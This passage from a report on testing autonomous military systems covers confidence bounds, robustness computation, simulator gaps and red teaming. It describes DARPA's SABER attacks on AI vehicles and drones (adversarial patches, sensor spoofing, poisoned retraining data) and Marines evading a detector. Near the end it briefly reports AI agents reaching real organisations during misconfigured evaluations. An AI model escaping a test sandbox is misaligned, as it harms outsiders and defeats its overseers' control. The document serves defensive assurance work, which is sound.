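Testers are also expected to combine evidence from simulations, mixed exercises and live trials over the life of a system. This is the only realistic way to cover many situations, but it conflicts with the February guidebook's warning about constant changes. Suppose the first version of a drone's software passes 200 tests, the second passes 50 and the third passes 10. Only 10 of these 260 passes are for the software that the army will receive. The other 250 count only to the extent that someone can show that later changes did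 not affect the tested behaviour.

### From a requirement to a test report

Tate and the September guidebook both recommend the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is dependable enough to use in a particular setting. Tate remarks that "a pile of evidence is not an argument". In his institute's framework, testers start with what they want to be able to claim, then work backward to the arguments that would support the claim, the evidence those arguments need, what to measure, and which instruments can measure it. The following example applies this approach to the directive's rule on areas, using an imaginary armed drone and invented results.

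1. Make the requirement testable. "Stay within the area" is too vague for a drone that may be wrong about where things are. Let *d* be the distance from the target to the nearest edge of the permitted area, as the drone calculates it, and *u* the largest error that its calculation might contain. The drone may attack a target inside the area only if

$$d > u$$

The system must break off or ask its operator if it cannot confirm that the target is inside the permitted area. If the target appears to be 200 metres inside and the possible error is 5 metres, the system may attack, but not if interference raises the possible error to 300 metres.

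2. Write the argument. The drone will respect the area if it estimates *u* correctly, if it applies the rule, and if it can still break off at that point. Each of these needs separate evidence, because a drone can apply the rule perfectly to a wrong estimate.

3. Choose the tests. Tate describes a tool from Johns Hopkins University, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, that can help. It takes results from simulations and fits a statistical model that estimates performance under the conditions in between. It then looks for places where performance changes steeply, and proposes extra tests there while still covering the rest. For the drone, it might concentrate on a certain strength of interference. The team also needs flights with a clean signal as a baseline, and a few live flights without warheads to check the simulator.

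4. Fit the instruments. The team has to record the drone's own estimate of *u* next to its true error, which needs an independent tracking system on the live flights. Without that record, a drone that broke off because it lost sight of the target would look like one that had noticed the interference.

5. Run the tests and report. In 400 simulated flights with interference, the drone breaks off 388 times, asks and waits nine times, and attacks a target outside the area three times. With a clean signal, it breaks off needlessly in four flights out of 100. A report that gave only the 99.25% pass rate would hide the most important finding. In all three bad flights the interference had built up slowly, and the drone's estimate of its own error had stayed low. The rule worked, but the estimate did not.

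The report should therefore say that the argument fails for slow interference, and state which software version and conditions the team tested. The commander can then forbid attacks near the edge of an area unless the drone has a second way of finding its position. If the developer changes the software instead, the team has to work out which of the 397 acceptable results from the old version still hold for the new one.

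### Faster approvals and the people who do the work

Speed is a priority in recent orders. Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons in September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and approvers must issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. They must also use test results from other parts of the government when commanders face the same threat.

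Repeating an identical review wastes time, and a base is in danger while it waits for working defences, so it matters what counts as a material change. Suppose testers tried a jammer at a remote desert base and the next commander wants to use it beside a civilian airport. The equipment and the threat are the same, but the assumption that nobody else nearby needs the radio signals no longer holds. A reviewer who looks only for changes to the equipment will miss that difference.

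The Pentagon is also reorganising how it tests autonomous systems. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a small Pentagon office as responsible for developmental testing and a joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a proposed new command its own authority over operational tests. Putting testers close to the units that use the weapons can make tests more realistic. But an organisation that must deploy drones quickly has a reason to test them leniently. It is also unclear how such an organisation's role would fit with that of the Pentagon's operational test office.

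People also have to apply the rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey asked about a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not about Directive 3000.09. Still, without monitoring, nobody may notice that a deployed system's surroundings have changed enough to require new tests.

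Officials told the auditors that more access to experts would help. In 2023, the Pentagon division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

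## What a passed test cannot show

The Pentagon's directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but gives no figure. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, quote a saying among engineers: "tests reveal the presence of problems, but not their absence". A long run of passes still provides some confidence, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much.

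### What 300 clean runs are worth

Suppose testers fly the patrol drone 300 times and it never marks a civilian vehicle as hostile. Let *p* be its probability of failing on any one flight. If the flights are independent, the probability of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The testers look for the value of *p* at which such a clean series would have only a 5% chance of happening:

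$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 clean flights, the upper bound is therefore about 1%. The same rule gave the 60 clean runs for the Patriot crews. The 95% confidence means that if the drone's true failure rate were 1% or more, at most about one in 20 such series would be clean. It is not a 95% probability that the drone is safe. A single failure in the 300 flights would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

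The bound also applies only to the mix of cases the testers used. Kroll and Berzins imagine software that identifies aircraft parts and is given mostly aeroplane parts. It could get every helicopter part wrong and still score well overall. If only 10 of 300 trials without a failure involved helicopter parts, the upper bound on the failure rate for those parts would be 26%.

A broken assumption makes matters worse, because the trials may contain no such cases at all. Let *q* be the share of real patrols on which an assumption is false, *p*<sub>0</sub> the failure rate when it is true and *p*<sub>1</sub> the failure rate when it is false. The overall failure rate is

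$$p = (1-q)\,p_0 + q\,p_1$$

If the testers always flew with a clean satellite signal, their 300 flights limit *p*<sub>0</sub> to about 1%, but *p*<sub>1</sub> could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the enemy interferes with the signal on 5% of patrols, the drone could fail on almost 6% of them. A million more flights with a clean signal would only bring that figure down to 5%.

Kroll and Berzins report that several software systems for predicting sepsis, a common and dangerous condition, did well at first, then became less useful in the same hospital over time or worked poorly in a different one. One possible reason is that doctors' habits changed as staff came and went.

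Testers can respond by flying with the interference switched on. If 300 of those flights are clean too, the bound on *p*<sub>1</sub> is also about 1%. (Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be nearly 10%.) The new bound applies to interference like the testers' own but not to kinds they didn't think of, and they need another series of flights for each further assumption.

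### Does performance collapse or fade?

Testers could run fewer series of tests if results under one condition helped predict results under the next, and Lohn gives some reason to hope that they do. He doubts both parts of the common description of AI as brittle: that it works well within certain limits and that it breaks easily outside them.

Lohn compares the error rates of neural networks with the failure rates that safety standards allow. In aviation, these range from roughly one failure in a thousand hours for the least critical software to one in a billion hours for the most critical. He admits that this simplifies the standards, some of which set no numerical limit on software failures. The best image classifiers of 2020 gave a wrong first answer for more than one picture in ten, even on pictures like those in their training set. A system that processes ten pictures a second processes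 36 million in a thousand hours, so it could make only one error in 36 million pictures and still meet the lowest aviation level.

That comparison is harsh, because one misread picture doesn't necessarily cause an accident. Lohn accepts that a system can be more reliable than its parts, for instance if a radar checks the camera or a human can step in. But this requires the parts to fail independently, and they often share a source of error, as the monitors on the Collins taxiing aircraft did.

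Newer classifiers may make fewer errors, but testing cannot easily prove the higher levels for any system. Showing fewer than one failure in a thousand hours takes 3,000 hours without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule. Showing fewer than one in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single machine.

Lohn's second point is more encouraging. He took 1,000 pictures and degraded them in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening and covering parts of them, at ten strengths each. Five networks that nobody had prepared for this mostly lost accuracy by degrees, though some changes caused sharper falls. He also cites results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. It got 3.1% of words wrong in one set of clear readings, 22.9% with Indian accents and 42.6% with simulated noise. People got 5.0%, 22.2% and 31.3% wrong on the same recordings. (Some of the accents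 and noise may have resembled the recogniser's training data.)

If performance fades gradually, testers can measure it at several distances from the original conditions and estimate what happens in between. Lohn suggests sorting conditions into rough levels, from familiar to very far from familiar, then matching the expected frequency of each level to a required performance. With invented figures for the patrol drone, the calculation looks like this:

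| Conditions | Share of patrols | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the tests | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Somewhat different | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| Very different | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
| All patrols | 100% | – | 0.57% |

More than half of the failures come from the 1% of patrols flown in very different conditions. If that share were 5%, at the expense of familiar conditions, the overall failure rate would triple to about 1.8%. The shares have to come from knowledge of the place where the drone will fly, because no test of the drone can supply them, and for a war that has not started they are largely guesswork.

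Testers also cannot count on performance declining gradually. Lohn's curves are averages over many pictures, whereas each of a robot's movements starts from where the last one left it, so one small error can lead to the next. Changing a table's height by a few centimetres made the robot arm that Majumdar and colleagues tested fail most of the time. Lohn's changes also left the right answer as it was. For example, a darkened picture of a dog still shows a dog. When the army reopens the patrol drone's road, the right answer changes but the pictures do not. Their distance from familiar pictures is then zero, so a curve of accuracy against distance cannot help testers predict the error.

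### Too many combinations to run

Assumptions also fail together, as they did when the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. A system with 20 assumptions, each either true or false, has 190 pairs of assumptions, 1,140 triples, and 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) possible states.

| What the testers break | Scenes | Runs, at 300 per scene |
|---|---|---|
| One assumption | 20 | 6,000 |
| Any two | 190 | 57,000 |
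| Any three | 1,140 | 342,000 |
| Every possible state | 1,048,576 | 314,572,800 |

A simulator that completes one run a minute would take 40 days to finish the pairs and about 600 years to finish the last row. A real system has more than 20 assumptions, and many of them can fail partially.

With careful planning, testers need only eight runs to try every pair of 20 assumptions in all four combinations: both true, both false, and each one false alone. They break each assumption in a different set of four runs that always includes the first. There are 35 such sets, which is more than enough for 20 assumptions. For any two assumptions, both are false in the first run, each is false alone in at least one other run, and both are true in at least one.

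The first run breaks all 20 assumptions at once. A drone that refuses to take off under those conditions has acted sensibly, but the testers learn nothing about any particular pair of assumptions. They also learn little about how often a fault will occur, because they run each combination only once.

### Computing what a design can tolerate

For some software, engineers can avoid running the combinations altogether. In *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020) define a design's robustness as the largest set of unexpected behaviours by its surroundings under which it still keeps a given safety rule, and they compute that set.

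One example is a radiation therapy machine resembling the Therac-25, which killed patients with overdoses. The machine can fire an electron beam or a far stronger X-ray beam. For X-rays, a part called the spreader must be in the beam's path to weaken it. The safety rule is that the machine must be in electron mode whenever it fires with the spreader out of the path.

The operator is supposed to press X or E to choose the beam, then Enter to confirm and B to fire. As long as operators do this, the design satisfies the rule. But suppose an operator presses X by mistake, goes back with the Up key, then presses E, Enter and B. The machine takes a moment to switch from X-rays to electrons. If the operator presses B before the switch is complete, the machine can fire an X-ray beam with the spreader already out of the way. Zhang and colleagues note that this corresponds to one of the failures behind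 the fatal overdoses.

The software works on a model of the machine that lists its possible states and the steps between them.

1. It adds an error state, which the model enters whenever it breaks the safety rule.

2. It works backward from the error. If the machine can reach the error through its own internal steps, the operator can no longer prevent the accident, so the software marks the earlier state as unsafe too.

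3. It removes the unsafe states. The key sequences that are still possible make up *W*, everything operators can do without causing an accident.

4. It subtracts the sequences that operators are supposed to use. If beh(*W*) is the set of safe sequences and beh(*E*) the set of expected ones, the robustness of machine *M* under rule *P* is

$$\Delta(M,E,P) = \{\sigma \in \text{beh}(W) : \sigma \notin \text{beh}(E)\}$$

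where *σ* stands for one sequence of keys.

5. It sorts the result into classes, because the set can be infinite. Two sequences belong together if they leave the expected path at the same point with the same key, and the software shows the shortest one in each class.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the design so that B fires the beam only after the switch is complete, and compared the two versions. The new design tolerates every operator error that the old one does, plus three classes of error that the old one does not, including the sequence X, Up, E, Enter, B. The comparison took less than a second.

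This result is stronger than any number of test runs could provide. A tester typing at ordinary speed might press the right keys a thousand times without ever doing so during a switch. The computation covers both possibilities because the model allows the switch to be either finished or unfinished.

### Why the answer depends on the model

"Every departure" means every sequence of the actions in the model, where the operator can press only a few keys. If the motor that moves the spreader sticks, the real machine enters a state that the model does not contain, so the computation doesn't cover it. Zhang and colleagues establish *Ĝ*, the guarantee on the model, in the formula by Li and colleagues. The assumption *A*, that the model fits the real machine, still needs separate evidence.

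A system can also pass a test because the safety rule leaves out something important. In their other case study, Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple network protocol that assumes a perfect connection. They expected it to tolerate no faults, but found that it tolerated corrupted messages. The rule required only that sending and delivering take turns, so the protocol could satisfy it even when it delivered the wrong message. Anyone who read only the result would have overrated the protocol.

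Zhang and colleagues' method covers only rules that forbid bad outcomes. A radiation machine that ignores every keystroke never breaks the rule about the spreader, just as a drone that always aborts never hits an embassy. They leave for later work the question of whether the patient gets treated.

The number of possible departures is a further obstacle. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) describes departures as extra steps added to a model of the surroundings. Even with four states and five actions, there are 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 possible steps and 2<sup>80</sup>, or about 10<sup>24</sup>, sets of them. The models of the radiation machine, the Therac-25, have 19 states each. The paper therefore replaces brute-force search with a more efficient method, and uses it to show that its model of the Therac-25 tolerates strictly fewer departures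 than its model of another machine, the Therac-20, until the software fault is fixed.

A neural network that turns camera pictures into movements has no comparable list of states. Engineers could model the patrol drone's software for handling orders and prove that it marks no vehicles after receiving a cancellation, whatever messages arrive before or after, but they could not prove in the same way that the drone recognises a family's car.

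Computation and testing can still support each other. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the computed sequences to help choose test cases. If the redesigned machine fires too early on a sequence that it tolerates in the model, the testers have found an error in the model.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

An enemy will look for a design's weak points and adapt to exploit them. Operator mistakes and network errors are not aimed at those weak points, and Lohn remarks that snow won't change the way it falls to defeat a camera.

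Squad X was a DARPA programme meant to give infantry squads AI as "a true partner", according to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019). Its developers built a system to detect people approaching a squad. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes how US Marines tried to get past it, as does Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. For six days the Marines walked around in front of the system to supply it with training data. On the seventh they played a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected. The robot stood in the middle of a roundabout, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*.

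Phil Root, then deputy director of a DARPA office, said that none of the eight Marines was detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

The developers had assumed that people approaching the squad would look like people walking. More days of walking would have produced more successes and a lower 3/*n* bound without revealing the problem. The Marines found it in a day, perhaps because they had spent the previous six days watching what the system was learning.

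Random testing can miss a failure that an opponent could exploit. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to approach the robot and the system always fails to detect one of them. If testers pick 300 approaches at random, they have a 97% chance of never trying that one, and they may report an excellent detection rate. An opponent who finds it can use it every time. The average failure rate matters when nobody is trying to make the system fail, but the worst case matters more when an opponent can look for it.

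The story is limited evidence because it is Root's recollection in a book, with no published record of the runs, and Scharre said it did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The game also did not test whether a system acts acceptably. A system that cannot identify a person under a box could still act acceptably by reporting that a box is crossing the road, because a soldier would know how to respond.

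### DARPA's hired opponents

The Marines acted as an improvised red team. In March 2025 DARPA invited bids for a programme to make such attacks systematic. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes two exercises with existing military machines. In the first, a government red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance and strikes.

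Contractors supply the methods of attack, which may include printed patterns that confuse a camera, false sensor signals, break-ins to computers and tampering with retraining data. Every attack has to work through the AI, so taking over the steering directly does not count. Much of the earlier research gave attackers full access to the model and complete control over its input, so DARPA considers it an open question how well such attacks would work in practice. SABER's red team gets no passwords, prepared back doors or advance copy of the model. A printed pattern has to work in real weather, with glare and at changing angles.

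Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four one-week experiments. In the first month, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. It returns with new tools in months three, six and nine, so it can learn from one experiment to the next.

DARPA measures success with a number called AI Red Team Effectiveness:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

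*P* is the machine's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower *P* means more damage. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three *θ* values are weights. DARPA wants the number to rise above the baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine. With invented values and equal weights of one third, a red team could reach the last target in two very different ways:

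| | *P* | *T* | *C* | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| Stronger attack | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.34 |
| Faster and cheaper attack | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 2.34 |

In the middle row, the vehicle slows to 28% of its normal speed. In the last row, it performs exactly as well as before, and only the ease of the attack has changed. Both cases matter to a commander, since easier attacks should be expected more often, but he needs the separate figures to tell them apart. Because the number measures the attackers' success, it also has no passing level for a vehicle.

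Speed is also a doubtful measure of behavior. A vehicle that detects false sensor signals and slows down may be doing the right thing, but the red team scores a success. If the attack makes the vehicle overlook a pedestrian and drive on at full speed, *P* stays at 1 and the attack appears to have failed. The exercise would need a separate record of collisions and near misses to show whether the vehicle behaved acceptably.

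A failed attack also shows only that one team, with its tools and a week on site, did not find a way in. A more skilled or better-funded team might succeed. The 3/*n* rule does not apply, because a red team's attempts are not random samples of what an enemy will do. The argument for red teaming is that it finds faults that random trials would miss, and that each fault it finds is certain to exist. The Marines needed only one day to show that the detector had a serious weakness.

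Bids for the DARPA programme were due in May 2025 and it was planned to last 24 months, so the second exercise should be upcoming or under way in October 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the first exercise has taken place or what the results were.

### When the test setup is wrong

Testers also make assumptions that can fail. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a surveillance system that looks for periscopes at sea. Real pictures contain hardly any enemy periscopes, so developers add simulated ones. Nobody can ensure that these resemble the periscopes a navy will meet in a future conflict.

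Testing in a simulator can miss problems that appear with a real vehicle. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) tested a self-driving golf cart on a fully virtual road and in a laboratory, where the real cart ran on rollers in front of printed panels of cars and people. Three problems appeared only in the laboratory. The cart often failed to recognise a vehicle ahead. After a single command to brake, it could not speed up again until it had stopped completely. Its laser scanner also missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot or misjudged their distance.

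According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the fault lay in the bought-in equipment, which behaved differently from what the developers had assumed, and not in the control algorithm. A virtual road built on the same assumption could not reveal this. The simulator also needed about a minute to process 57 seconds of driving, and the delays varied from run to run, so the researchers could not repeat a test exactly. If a changed version of the software did better, they could not be sure that the change was the reason.

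The laboratory could also make the cart fail where it might have succeeded on a road. The cart's software often mistook the printed car for a bed, probably because of the white space around it on the panel. Real cars have no such border, so this failure is weak evidence about what the cart would do on a road. The room was also small, so the researchers shortened all the distances, unintentionally breaking the assumption that the vision sensors would be used at the distances they were made for. The sensors were much less accurate at close range.

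The best remedy is to use several kinds of test with different weaknesses. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a varied programme, and still value simulation because it can stage an accident without hurting anyone. If the cart brakes correctly on the virtual road, on the rollers and on a test track, a quirk of one setup is unlikely to explain all three results. But different setups can miss the same hazard. The scenarios for the virtual road and the laboratory came from the same design specifications and safety analysis, so a hazard missing from those documents would have been missing from both sets of scenarios.

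Testers also assume that a test affects nobody outside it. In July 2026 an AI developer disclosed that its agents had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Such a leak can harm outsiders, and it also spoils the result because the system is no longer acting under the conditions the testers set.

Testers can check the isolation of a test as they would any other assumption. Before the run, they can send harmless messages from inside the test network and confirm that none gets out. During the run, a separate monitor can watch the boundary, although it will miss some breaches and raise some false alarms. For the patrol drone, testers should first check the connection to the shared map. If a test flight writes to the real map, a family's car that the testers placed on the road could become a real target.
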